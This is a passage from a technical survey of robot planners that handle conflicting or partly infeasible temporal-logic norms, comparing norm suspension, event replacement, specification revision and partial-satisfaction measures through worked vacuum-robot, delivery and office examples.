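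In the puddle scenario, the robot also has the norm against damage. Room 1 contains a puddle that would damage the robot if vacuumed but evaporates within three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming would have a cost of 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in Room 2 in the meantime, the robot goes there and cleans it up.

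The next scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which doesn't evaporate and injures the person every time they enter Room 1. The robot cannot warn anyone. Ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, and vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums the glass and accepts the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz give no figure for ignoring the glass forever, but their probabilities imply an expected cost of about 260,000.

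In the last scenario the person is on the phone and the robot has all four norms. It can now warn the person, who can then enter the room without injury. The robot takes one step to reach the person, and the call is still going on then with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of the interruption is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass on the floor forever, at a cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

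| Scenario | Option | Violation cost | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait until it evaporates | 2.9701 | yes |
| Puddle | Vacuum it | 200 | no |
| Glass, no warning possible | Ignore it for one step | at least 5,001 | no |
| Glass, no warning possible | Vacuum it | 200 | yes |
| Glass, person on the phone | Warn, then ignore the glass | 103.96 | yes |
| Glass, person on the phone | Vacuum it | 200 | no |

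Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the robot's behaviour and work out these costs, but they report no repeated runs and no comparison with another planner. Kasenberg says that in every simulated domain the results matched the researchers' intuition about the right behaviour. Because the researchers also chose the weights, the match is evidence that the planner does what the weights imply, but much weaker evidence that 200 and 5 are the right weights. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz instead infer weights from observed behaviour.

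The figure of 5,001 also shows that the examples don't match the formal definition. It includes 40,000 multiplied by the probability that the person walks in, which assumes that the robot suspends the injury norm only if an injury happens. In the product MDP, the robot chooses its norm actions together with its ordinary action, before it knows where the person will go. Keeping the injury norm would risk breaking it permanently, so the robot would have to suspend it in advance, and the figure for ignoring the glass for one step would be 40,001.

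Vacuuming the glass has the lower cost on either reading, but the choice of reading matters a great deal when cleaning is the only norm. Since a new mess may appear at any step, a robot that must decide before seeing a step's outcome can never safely keep the cleaning norm. It would suspend the norm at every step, at a total cost of 100 whether it cleaned or not. Revising the record afterwards wouldn't help, because value iteration would already have found no advantage in cleaning. The simulated robot did clean, so the program presumably handled this differently from the written definition. Anyone implementing the method should let the planner choose the norm actions for a step after the outcome of that step, as in the arithmetic of the examples.

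### A more patient robot makes the opposite choice

Of the 103.96 for warning the person and leaving the glass, 100 comes from the glass lying there forever. That part depends entirely on the discount factor. By the paper's formula, warning and then ignoring costs

4γ + 1/(1 − γ),

while vacuuming at once costs 200 whatever γ is. Kasenberg and Scheutz tried only γ = 0.99, and the comparison that follows is a new calculation from their formula. At γ = 0.95 the cost of warning and ignoring is 23.8. It passes 200 when γ is about 0.995, and at γ = 0.999 it is about 1,004. A robot with a discount factor of 0.999 would therefore vacuum up the glass and damage itself, with the same norms, the same weights and the same room.

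Neither choice is obviously wrong. Someone who thinks of the glass as a nuisance for the next hour may prefer the warning, and someone who expects it to lie there for a year may prefer that the robot take the damage. But a designer who sets the weights at 1 and 200 would probably think that these weights alone determine how much cleanliness is worth a damaged robot, when the answer also depends on γ. Even with a weight of 40,000, one injury to a person carries a smaller penalty than a room that stays dirty forever if γ is above 0.999975.

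The length of a time step has a similar effect. If the designer halves the step and adjusts γ to √0.99, about 0.995, so that costs shrink at the same rate per minute, the dirty floor requires twice as many suspensions and its total rises from 100 to about 199.5. If damage to the robot is still a single event that costs 200, warning and ignoring now costs about 203.5, so the robot vacuums. Weighting each suspension by the duration of the step, as the 2013 planners do, would prevent this for the floor, but the designer would still have to choose a duration for the damage.

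### A task that cannot be done

The four vacuum norms all begin with "always", and a robot can avoid breaking any such norm by suspending it at every step, at a finite cost. Norms that require something to happen are different. Suppose the robot's only norm is F p, where p is something it cannot bring about, such as visiting a locked room.

The automaton stays in "waiting" if the robot keeps this norm, because p is false, and also if the robot suspends it, because suspension freezes the automaton. It therefore never reaches "done", so the product contains no accepting component. Every state then keeps its initial maximum cost, w/(1 − γ), and all policies tie. While running, the robot also has no usable record of its past, because the rule for choosing a record ignores every state that cannot reach an accepting component.

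The failure spreads to other norms because a component has to satisfy the acceptance conditions of all the norms together. Adding one impossible task to the vacuum robot's list therefore removes every accepting component, and the planner can no longer distinguish a policy that clears the broken glass from one that leaves it for the person to step on. An impossible task is a norm conflict by Kasenberg's own definition, so the method should cover this case.

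Tasks that are possible but uncertain also get distorted costs. If the robot fails at one and has no other chance, it ends up in a state with the maximum cost for the whole list of norms. If we add "eventually visit the kitchen" to the four vacuum norms with a weight of 1, that maximum is about 4 million. A 2 percent risk that the kitchen door locks at the next step then counts for about 80,000, twice as much as an injury. By these definitions, the robot would let a person be injured to avoid that risk of missing a visit whose weight is 1.

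*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a revised planner that avoids both problems. It accepts only safety and co-safe formulas, and it replaces the cost per step with a score. A safety rule scores −1 once the robot has broken it, a co-safe task scores 1 once the robot has fulfilled it, and anything else scores 0. An impossible task scores 0 under every policy, so the choice between policies depends only on the other norms. The scores are not discounted, so the reversal at 0.995 cannot occur. Norms can have priorities as well as weights. No number of lower-priority norms outweighs a norm of higher priority, and weights matter only among norms of equal priority.

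With this revision, the score no longer depends on how long a violation lasts. The four delivery plans all score −1 for personal space, as they did under the plain yes-or-no verdict. A robot with the norm to keep all rooms clean would score −1 at the first mess, and cleaning it up would not improve the score.

Counting objects restores some gradation. In the example, a shopping robot has a rule against leaving the store with things it hasn't paid for. A designer can write the rule so that each stolen object adds a separate penalty. When the robot has enough money for either a pair of glasses or a watch, it buys one and leaves the other behind. Asked why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that this "would have violated more important rules".

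### Size, unknown worlds and later methods

Kasenberg and Scheutz state that their algorithm needs time and memory exponential in the number of norms. Each ordinary action comes in one version for every combination of keeping and suspending norms, which makes 16 versions with four norms and 1,024 with ten. The states multiply too, because each automaton needs at least two, so with ten norms the product has about a million times as many state-action pairs as the original model. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest heuristics for picking out the norms relevant to a situation, but leave these to future work. The 2020 planner is still exponential, and Kasenberg and colleagues call it "impractical for nontrivial domains" on their conference poster.

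The planner also needs the exact probability of every outcome of every action. In the phone-call scenario, the robot has to know that there is a 0.8 probability that the person will still be talking one step later. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, credits the method with producing behaviour that conforms to conflicting obligations, but names the need for known probabilities as a restriction. A reinforcement learning agent, which improves by trial and error, usually starts without them.

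Neufeld's other objection is that the method would not support contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. For example, a travelling merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but, if attacked in one, must negotiate and not fight. This objection seems too strong for simple cases. Suppose a robot has the norm G ¬interrupt with weight 5 and the norm G(interrupt → X apologise) with weight 1. Each norm has its own keep-or-suspend choice, so suspending the first leaves the second in force. Without discounting, the robot incurs no penalty if it never interrupts, 5 if it interrupts once and apologises, and 6 if it interrupts once without apologising, which is the right order under the two norms.

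Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) give a later, milder assessment in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. They say that the method handles norms "to an extent" and do not mention contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions.

Their own method needs no model of the world. A formula defines what counts as a violation, an automaton detects violations, and the agent receives a penalty for each one detected. They chose penalties after finding that rewards for compliance backfire. In their example, a merchant must not cut wood from trees, and no reward for each compliant step works. It would have to exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but stay below 60.0 to stop the merchant from loitering in a dangerous area to collect more rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this problem because their scheme doesn't reward compliance and only penalizes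 suspending a norm.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls model-based methods in general "hardly scalable", since a real environment can have too many states to store. Alcaraz builds on a learner of Neufeld's that keeps running estimates of each action's reward and expected number of violations. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those with the fewest expected violations. It can learn without knowing the environment's probabilities, but its policy is not guaranteed to be the least bad one, at least until it has learned enough.

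Adam and Eiter (2025) make a different complaint in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method computes a policy from scratch, so it doesn't help someone who has already trained an agent and then discovers that a norm is missing. Adam and Eiter keep the trained policy and correct it as it runs. At each step, a logic program searches for the plan over the next few steps that minimises the penalties for violations while staying close to the actions the trained policy prefers.

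In one test, an agent trained to play Pac-Man received a new norm against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games on the largest maze, the trained agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game. With corrections planned six steps ahead, it ate about 0.03 and won 88 percent of games instead of 81, though its average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212. These tests are much larger than the two-room simulation, but they still depend on a model of the game's rules, and the program weights earlier violations more heavily than later ones.

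The short horizon also brings back the problem of the broken glass in another form. Over six steps, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor is at most 6, plus about 4 for interrupting the phone call. A planner with that horizon and these weights would prefer this to the penalty of 200 for damage. Because it replans at every step, it would keep leaving the glass there indefinitely.

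## Replacing events at a price: the carpet and slippers planner

A user tells a robot to stay off the carpets until it has reached the slippers, but the only way to the slippers crosses a carpet. No plan satisfies this instruction, which is written ¬carpet U slippers. Erasing steps from a plan can remove the crossing but cannot add a missing visit to the slippers. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) covers both kinds of failure by letting the planner treat one event as another for a penalty.

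The user sets a price for each proposition, here 1 for the carpet and 10 for the slippers. A robot that stays where it is has a violation cost of 10 because it misses the slippers. A robot that crosses one carpet to reach the slippers has a violation cost of 1, so the planner chooses the crossing.

### Reading one event as another

At each moment the robot observes a set of propositions, σ, and the planner may read it as a different set, τ. The price of doing so depends on the propositions that are in one set but not in both, written σ Δ τ. If c(p) is the user's price for proposition p, there are two ways to calculate it:

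- max rule: η(σ, τ) = the largest c(p) among the propositions in σ Δ τ
- sum rule: η(σ, τ) = the total of c(p) over the propositions in σ Δ τ

Under both rules, reading an observation unchanged has zero cost. Lahijanian and colleagues recommend the sum rule for independent tasks and the max rule for dependent tasks, where skipping several is no worse than skipping the most important of them.

The choice between the max and sum rules can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot must also visit its charger at some point, and missing the charger carries a penalty of 1. Under the max rule, the planner can treat the moment on the carpet as a visit to the charger and keep the penalty at 1, the same as for the carpet alone, so the robot can skip the charger with no added penalty. Under the sum rule, the same replacement gives a penalty of 2.

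The distance to satisfaction of a trajectory w is the lowest total price of turning it into one that obeys the formula φ:

distance(w, φ) = min Σᵢ η(wᵢ, vᵢ), over all trajectories v that satisfy φ and have the same length as w.

For the robot that crosses the carpet, the cheapest reading is this:

| The robot observes | The planner reads | Price | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 | waiting |
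| carpet | nothing | 1 | waiting |
| nothing | nothing | 0 | waiting |
| slippers | slippers | 0 | done |

To find the reading with the lowest weight, the planner uses a weighted automaton. It has the same states as the formula's automaton, here "waiting", "done" and "broken", but each transition has two labels, the actual observation and the one the planner reads in its place. The second label determines the next state, and η gives the weight. When the robot observes carpet in "waiting", the planner can read it as carpet with weight 0 and move to "broken", read it as nothing with weight 1 and stay in "waiting", or add the slippers with weight 10 and move to "done". The number of transitions grows at most quadratically, and a program can generate them as needed.

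The planner combines this automaton with a map of the building and searches for the path with the lowest distance to satisfaction. If several paths tie, it chooses the one that is easiest to drive, judging by how well a lower-level planner has steered the robot through each area so far. The search takes polynomial time.

### An office with closed doors

Lahijanian and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car-like robot in an office with five marked places. Places 0 to 3 are in separate offices and place 4 is in a conference room. The price is 3 for place 1, 2 for place 3, and 1 for the others. The doors to places 0 and 1 are closed, so none of the three tasks can be fully completed. In the third task, obstacles also block the corridors.

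| Task | What the robot does | Distance to satisfaction | Mean planning time, doors known | Mean planning time, doors unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order | Visits 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 4.13 s | 23.17 s |
| Visit 1 and then 3, or 0 and then 4 | Visits 4 | 1 | 2.36 s | 9.69 s |
| Keep off 3 and 4 until 2 is visited, then visit 1 and then 3, or visit 0 | Drives over 4 to reach 2 and stops | 2 | 2.66 s | 7.69 s |

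The times are means over 50 runs. In the last column, the robot does not know which doors are closed. Its sensor detects a closed door from one unit away, and each time it finds one, it brakes and plans again. In the first task, it starts with a plan that satisfies the whole formula. When it finds one door to place 0 closed, it heads for the other door. When that is closed too, it switches to a plan with a distance of 1, and after finding place 1 closed, it ends with a distance of 4.

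The third task has a weakness that Lahijanian and colleagues do not mention. Under their price list, a robot that drives only a little way along the corridor has a distance of 2, the same as one that drives over a forbidden place to reach place 2. This is because the planner can make up for the missing visits to places 2 and 0 at a price of 1 each. A user who wanted place 2 visited would have to give that visit a higher price.

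Each proposition also has only one price, whichever way the robot fails. For place 4, a price of 1 applies both when the robot misses a required visit and when it enters while the place is off limits. A user therefore cannot set a higher price for intruding on a meeting than for missing a visit.

### What it means to buy an event

If the task is F kitchen and the kitchen is locked, the distance to satisfaction is the price of the kitchen. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, a single impossible task made all policies tie. Here it adds the same amount to every plan's distance, so the planner can still compare plans on everything else. But that amount doesn't depend on how close the robot gets to the kitchen, so the measure doesn't reflect partial progress.

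Buying also caps the distance at 10 in the slippers example, since the planner can buy the slippers at the first observation. Because of the word "until", this also ends the ban on carpets. A route across eleven separate carpets therefore has the same distance as staying put, and so does a route that crosses every carpet in the room and never reaches the slippers. The planner would not produce such a plan, because its path ends as soon as the automaton reaches "done", but someone using the measure to judge a trajectory afterwards would get a very lenient score.

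### Episodes instead of seconds

The definition adds an observation to the trajectory only when it differs from the previous one. A robot that parks on a carpet for an hour produces the same sequence as one that crosses it in two seconds, so both have a cost of 1. The measure therefore counts episodes, while erasure counts steps or seconds.

The method accepts only co-safe formulas, which cannot contain G, so the norm G(d ≥ 1.0 m) needs a different form to score the four delivery plans. Because all four plans end with a delivery, the norm can become ¬close U delivered, where "close" means the robot is less than 1.0 m from a person. The price of "close" is 1.

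| Plan | Observations after merging | Distance to satisfaction | Steps to erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing, close, nothing, delivered | 1 | 1 |
| B | nothing, close, nothing, delivered | 1 | 5 |
| C | nothing, close, delivered | 1 | 3 |
| D | nothing, close, nothing, close, nothing, delivered | 2 | 2 |

Plan D is now the worst, although the robot is close to people for only two seconds, while plan B ties for best despite five seconds at 0.9 m. The figure for D holds only if "delivered" has a price of at least 2. At a price of 1, the planner would insert "delivered" at the first step and all four plans would tie.

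Counting episodes suits a rule whose harm comes from the event itself, such as startling someone or crossing a line, but it is a poor fit for a rule against blocking a doorway. It is also sensitive to noise. If the measured distance in plan B rose to 1.01 m for a single step in the middle, the cost would double.

The measure also ignores depth, but a designer can recover some of it by adding a second proposition. If "touching distance" means less than 0.5 m and costs 5, plan A has a cost of 6 under the sum rule and becomes the worst plan. But finer labels also undo some of the merging. A robot that approaches gradually, from 0.8 m to 0.4 m and back, now produces three separate observations, which cost 1, 6 and 1.

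The search procedure, as printed, does not merge observations. It adds a price for every labelled cell the robot enters, so crossing a three-cell carpet adds 3 to the total. The office results fit this procedure better than they fit the definition. In the first task, a robot that drives from the corridor to places 2, 3 and 4 makes only one merged observation before reaching place 2. That observation cannot stand for visits to both place 0 and place 1, because those must happen at different moments. Under the definition, the lowest total would therefore be 5, but the reported distance is 4. Anyone who wants to count episodes should add merging to the search or make each carpet a single cell.

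### Trading success against violation

Sometimes a task is possible but risky. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* describes a home robot that must take a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, and the robot gets through safely with probability 0.6. The route through the bedroom always succeeds.

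The method sets a price for each pair of propositions. Treating the bedroom as the common room has a price of 1, and treating either of those rooms as the kitchen has a price of 10. Because prices are set for pairs, intruding on place 4 and missing a visit to it are different replacements and can have different prices. The planner evaluates each plan by the probability of completing the task after any replacements and by the expected price of those replacements. In the dishes example, the direct route completes the task with probability 0.6 at a price of 0, and the bedroom route completes it with probability 1 at a price of 1. If the robot chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability, it completes the task with probability 0.8 at an expected price of 0.5. The method computes the whole curve of best trade-offs, and the user chooses a point on it.

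In a larger simulation, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid has to visit three regions in order without hitting an obstacle. Its moves often don't take it to the intended cell.

| Success probability | Expected price | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | Attempts all three visits |
| 0.88 | 1.9 | Skips the second region, which is the hardest to reach |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | Stops wherever a collision becomes likely |
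| 1 | 5.7 | Stays at its starting position |

The probability is misleading on its own, as the last row shows. A robot that never moves counts as succeeding every time because the planner has replaced all three visits, whose prices add up to 6, slightly more than the reported 5.7. The second row is the useful one because giving up one region more than doubles the chance of completing the rest. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska checked the probabilities with 1,000 simulated runs, which agreed to within 2 percent.

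This method keeps repeated observations, so three steps in the bedroom cost 3. With a price of 1 per close step and a high price on faking the delivery, plans A, B, C and D would cost 1, 5, 3 and 2, as they do under erasure. The planner's main computational burden is copying every action for each combination of replacements that the action's possible outcomes allow, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The models in the grid tests stayed small, at 3,257 and 3,930 state-action pairs.

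### Changing the rule itself

A planner can also weaken the norm until some plan satisfies it, and measure how much the norm changed. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) does this on the norm's automaton, where each transition has a condition such as "at area 4 and not at area 2". The planner may drop individual parts of these conditions, and the distance between the old norm and the new one is the number of parts dropped.

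In one example, two objects can move among three locations, but only one object can move at a time. One norm requires object 2 to be in location 3 after object 1 arrives there, and the other keeps object 1 out of location 3 until object 2 is there. Only a simultaneous arrival would satisfy both, which is impossible in the model. The program drops the condition that object 1 reach location 3, so object 1 stays where it is. The dropped condition shows the user which part of the request was the obstacle, which a violation cost alone does not.

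This distance is a coarse measure of behaviour, because a dropped condition counts once however often the plan uses it. Dropping "not close" from one transition is enough for each of the four delivery plans, so all four have a distance of 1. The distance also depends on how the automaton's conditions are written. Halder and colleagues' objection to measures from outside the logic therefore applies more strongly here than to erasure.

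Counting each part only once also makes the problem hard. In ordinary route planning, the best route to a junction is the same wherever the traveller goes next. Here, two routes to the same point may each require dropping two parts, and the better one is whichever has already dropped a part that the rest of the route also requires dropping. Kim and colleagues prove that finding the minimal revision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their faster method adapts a standard shortest-path search and stores only one set of dropped parts per point, so it can miss the best answer.

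Kim and colleagues compared the fast method with an exhaustive search on 200 random problems of each size. At the largest size, 529 nodes, the exhaustive search finished 137 problems within eight hours each, and the fast method finished all 200 in 1.88 seconds on average. Where both finished, the fast method's answer was usually the same size as the best one and at most a third larger. But this comparison leaves out the problems that the exhaustive search did not finish. At 529 nodes, the exhaustive search's answers never dropped more than 5 parts, while the fast method's dropped up to 30, so the tests give little evidence about hard cases. Kim and colleagues also construct examples in which the fast method's answer is worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large factor.

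### Relaxed automata for partly impossible tasks

Lahijanian and colleagues' planner handles only tasks that finish. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2020) covers patrols that go on forever by relaxing the product of map and automaton. The relaxed product has an edge wherever the robot can make the move and the automaton could change state under some observation, not necessarily the actual one. Each edge's violation cost is the number of propositions by which the actual observation differs from the nearest one that would allow the change of state.

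This is the sum rule with every price set to 1 and a charge at every step. Under G ¬close, plans A, B, C and D again cost 1, 5, 3 and 2. But with equal prices, the costs no longer reflect the user's preferences. In the slippers task, giving up and taking a single step on the carpet both cost 1, so the robot has no reason to cross. The designer can avoid this by declaring some norms hard, which makes the cost of breaking them infinite. If reaching the slippers is a hard norm and avoiding the carpet is a soft one, the robot crosses.

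In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, a hard norm required a robot to avoid obstacles. The robot also had to keep visiting a base, a survey point, a report station and a supply station in turn. Along the way it collected rewards that changed over time, looking four steps ahead. After 100 of the 200 steps, all survey points disappeared and the robot switched to a revised patrol. Each planning step took 1 to 3 seconds, and the mean on a 50-by-50 grid was about 6 seconds. Replanning takes fairly little computation because new information changes only the edge weights, not the edges, so the planner does not have to work out again which accepting states the robot can keep revisiting.

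The extra edges also help under uncertainty, because an impossible task no longer removes every accepting component. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) extends the relaxed product to MDPs. Its planner weighs the probability of satisfying the task, the violation, and the cost of moving. It uses the average violation per step, which stays finite on an endless run. But this average falls when the robot idles between violations. It also ignores any finite number of violations at the start, so the method optimises the opening stretch of a plan as well as the part that repeats.

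### Learning to drive the least bad route

The planners described so far need a model of how the robot moves. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning for robots whose dynamics are unknown. It measures violation by the same difference between observations and adds it up over the run. On an endless patrol with one unreachable region, every lap adds to the sum, so the total would be infinite for every plan. The paper's finite version counts only the opening stretch and one lap.

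The method keeps the violation cost out of the learner's reward, because including it would make the learner balance two goals at once, and it is hard to control how well the learner does so. A sampling-based planner first finds the least-violating path on a map, weighting violation much more heavily than distance. The method then cuts the path into stretches, each with one goal region, and trains a separate neural network to drive the robot along each stretch. The reward is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal than it has been before, larger when it arrives, and negative when it hits an obstacle.

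In the tests, a simulated car had to keep visiting three regions and its starting point in order, with obstacles all around the second region. A simulated quadrotor had a similar task in three dimensions. The method learned both tasks better than the alternatives, which included rewards based directly on the automaton and rewards based on straight-line distance to the goal. The results support using a planned path to guide learning among obstacles. They don't test the violation measure, because the planner chooses which norms to break before learning starts, and it needs an accurate map to make that choice.

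## Crediting the parts of a task that get done: service robots and locked rooms

A robot that has to check three offices may find one of them locked. Planners that replace events for a penalty can still compare plans, but someone must first set a penalty for each missed visit. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes's *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2015) proposed a measure that needs no such penalties. It credits the robot for each step towards finishing the task, and the task's automaton determines how much each step is worth.

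### Distance to a finished task

The method applies to co-safe tasks. Each state q of the task's automaton gets a distance d(q), which is 0 for the accepting state. For any other state with a path to acceptance,

d(q) = min over next states q′ of [d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′)].

Here n(q, q′) is the number of different observations that take the automaton from q to q′. Three propositions, for example, give eight possible observations. Lacerda and colleagues assume that a change of state is easier to bring about if more observations trigger it, so such a change adds less distance. A state with no path to acceptance gets the largest distance, the total number of states in the automaton.

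For a step from q to q′, progress is the reduction in distance, max{0, d(q) − d(q′)}, and it counts only if the automaton cannot get back from q′ to q. Without that condition, a robot could collect unlimited credit by repeating a cycle of states. The progress of a trajectory is the sum over its steps.

Suppose a robot must visit two rooms and stay off a fire exit until it has visited both, written (¬exit U room1) ∧ (¬exit U room2). The automaton has five states, two of which are symmetric (only room 1 visited, only room 2 visited). In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019), Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues later replaced 1/n with log₂(N/n), where N is the number of possible observations.

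| Automaton state | Distance, 2015 formula | Distance, 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room visited | 0.5 | 2 |
| One room visited | 0.25 | 1 |
| Both rooms visited | 0 | 0 |
| Entered the fire exit too early | 5 | 15 |

With the 2019 formula, the distance is the number of rooms left to visit. The paper's drawing of this automaton gives 40 for the last row instead of 15, but this difference does not affect any plan. Moving any distance away from acceptance counts as zero progress.

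Lacerda and colleagues state that the two formulas put the states in the same order, which is true here but not in general. With four propositions, a state that still needs five separate events, one after another, has a distance of 0.625 under the 2015 formula and 5 under the 2019 one. A state that needs all four propositions to be true at once has distances of 1 and 4, so the two formulas put these states in opposite orders.

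### Probability, then progress, then time

In strict order of priority, the planner maximises the probability of completing the whole task, maximises the expected progress, and minimises the expected cost, which is usually travel time. If progress came first, the robot might choose a policy that nearly always gets close to completion but can never reach it. If time came first, the robot would do best by making the task impossible as soon as possible, because time is no longer counted once no further progress can be made. A designer who cares more about partial results can swap probability and progress.

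Lacerda and colleagues don't discount the cost, so a cost of 11.8 minutes is 11.8 minutes of actual time. But an undiscounted cost can be infinite if the robot never finishes. To keep the sum finite, the planner removes every part of the product of world and automaton where no further progress is possible.

In the test, a simulated robot had to visit three rooms in a six-room office without entering a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, and the robot could find out only by checking. The direct route from its starting point would have taken the robot to the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the planner chose a longer route that avoided this risk. The whole task then succeeded with probability 0.729, the probability that all three doors are open. The expected time was 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed ones, which are shorter because the robot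 visits fewer rooms.

When the robot finds a closed door, it goes on to the nearest room it has not visited. A planner that maximises only the probability of success gives no instructions for that situation, so the robot stops. Given the door probabilities, a robot that stops at the first closed door visits 2.44 rooms on average, and one that carries on visits 2.7. The gain is modest because the doors are usually open, and it would be larger if more of them were locked.

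The 2015 planner took about nine minutes to solve this problem, whose product had 21,222 states. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes reduced that to about ten seconds in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*. The faster method keeps one table of values for each objective and updates all three together. It compares actions by probability, breaking ties by progress and then by time.

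By 2019 the planner was running on real robots, which worked for up to four months at a time in places such as a care home in Vienna and offices in England. They estimated travel times and the chance of getting through for each time of day, since a corridor near a staff kitchen is harder to cross at lunchtime. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the robots completed in full or in part, so the deployments are evidence that the software is practical but offer little evidence about whether using progress to choose partial plans leads to good ones.

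### Rewards for whole formulas

Tůmová and colleagues give partial credit in a simpler way. The user lists formulas φ₁, …, φₙ and assigns a reward to each, and a plan's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the formulas it fully satisfies. If the reward for φᵢ is 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, each formula is worth more than all the later ones together, so the formulas are in strict priority order.

Their planner finds the best plan with one search, because it builds a single automaton with a layer for every formula. Searching separately for a plan that satisfies each subset of the list would take up to 2ⁿ searches. A run can skip a layer and lose its reward. If it enters the layer, it earns the reward but has to meet that formula's acceptance condition before it can move on. The search looks for the repeating cycle that collects the most reward.

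The test of the method was a simulated military rescue with three captured units, two aircraft and a ground vehicle. Each rescued unit was worth 10, picking up the third unit last was also worth 10, and each vehicle that returned was worth 1. Rescuing all three units was impossible. The best strategy earned 32 by rescuing two units in the right order and sacrificing one aircraft.

A formula counts for nothing until it is completely satisfied. If the ground vehicle picks up a unit but breaks down at the gate of the base, it gets no credit for that unit. The progress measure would credit the pickup.

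### Counting the satisfied parts of a formula

In *Partial Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems*, Cardona and Vasile give credit for the parts of a formula that are satisfied. In one example, a team of four robots with cameras has a mission that needs three robots at location A and two at location B at the same time, one more robot than the team has. The team should complete one job and do what it can of the other.

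A formula is structured as a tree, with the whole formula at the top, the parts joined by its main operator one level down, and so on to the basic comparisons at the bottom. The method counts how many parts a plan satisfies at each level, counting a part separately at each time step where it has to hold. It compares plans from the top level down, so one extra satisfied part at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. Parts near the top tend to be larger, and satisfying them matters more. Among plans that satisfy the same parts, the planner then maximises the smallest margin, which is the STL robustness of those parts.

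The paper also offers a faster version that maximises a satisfied fraction. The fraction is the average over the parts or time steps for "and" and "always", and the highest fraction among them for "or" and "eventually". In one test, the robot had to be in region B and in region D during the same twelve time steps. The strict count sent it to D, but the faster version put it at a point that met the horizontal limits of D and the vertical limits of B, so it completed neither job.

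By the paper's coordinates, that point lies in region A, where the robot had to start. There it meets three of the four limits for B and three of the four for D, or six out of eight. In D it meets all four limits for D and two for B, which is also six out of eight. The fraction therefore gives a robot that stays at its starting point the same score as one that does half the work. Cardona and Vasile say they made the case symmetrical by hand to show this weakness, and that the tie disappears if the two time windows differ.

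In their larger test, a team of robots with different sensors goes to farm plots. For two missions that the team could not complete, the three versions of the method reported satisfied fractions between 0.93 and 0.99, in less than two seconds each. An existing planner took a little over two seconds and returned robustness scores of −6 and −4, which do not show how much of each mission succeeded.

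### One room out of three

Suppose a robot has the mission F room1 ∧ (F room2 ∧ F room3), but its battery allows only one visit. The user has given the rooms rewards of 2, 1 and 5.

| Plan | Travel time | Progress (2019 formula) | Reward | Satisfied parts one level below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit room 1 | 60 s | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Visit room 2 | 30 s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit room 3 | 90 s | 1 | 5 | 0 |

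The robot goes to a different room under each method. With the progress measure, all three rooms earn the same amount, so the robot chooses by travel time and goes to room 2. With the rewards, it goes to room 3. With counting parts, it goes to room 1, because F room1 is directly below the top "and", whereas each of the other visits is only half of the bracketed part.

Moving the brackets changes the last result, even though the formulas mean the same thing. If the user writes (F room1 ∧ F room2) ∧ F room3, counting parts favours room 3. If the user joins the three visits without inner brackets, all three rooms tie.

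Cardona and Vasile intend brackets as a way for the user to set priorities, and they suggest moving a part up or down the ranking by adding operators that don't change the formula's meaning. This is reasonable if an expert writes the formula by hand, but risky if software translates the mission from ordinary language. The usual test of a translation, which Schön and colleagues also apply, accepts any formula with the right meaning, so two correct translations of one instruction could send the robot to different rooms.

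Progress doesn't have this problem as long as the planner reduces the automaton to its smallest form, which is the same for all formulas with the same meaning. Lacerda and colleagues recommend the smallest form because it saves computation, but they don't require it. The rewards of Tůmová and colleagues don't change if the user rewrites a formula, but they do change if the user divides the list differently. If visits to rooms 1 and 2 form a single entry on the list, a robot that visits only one of them gets no reward for that entry.

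### The four delivery plans

Progress requires a co-safe norm, so the delivery robot's norm becomes ¬close U delivered, as it did for event replacement. The automaton has the states "waiting", "done" and "broken". All four plans take it from "waiting" to "broken", however small the breach, and no path leads from "broken" to "done".

Each plan therefore has zero probability of success and zero progress. Travel time cannot break the tie, because the planner counts it only while further progress is possible, and here none was possible from the start. Rewards for whole formulas are also zero for all four plans.

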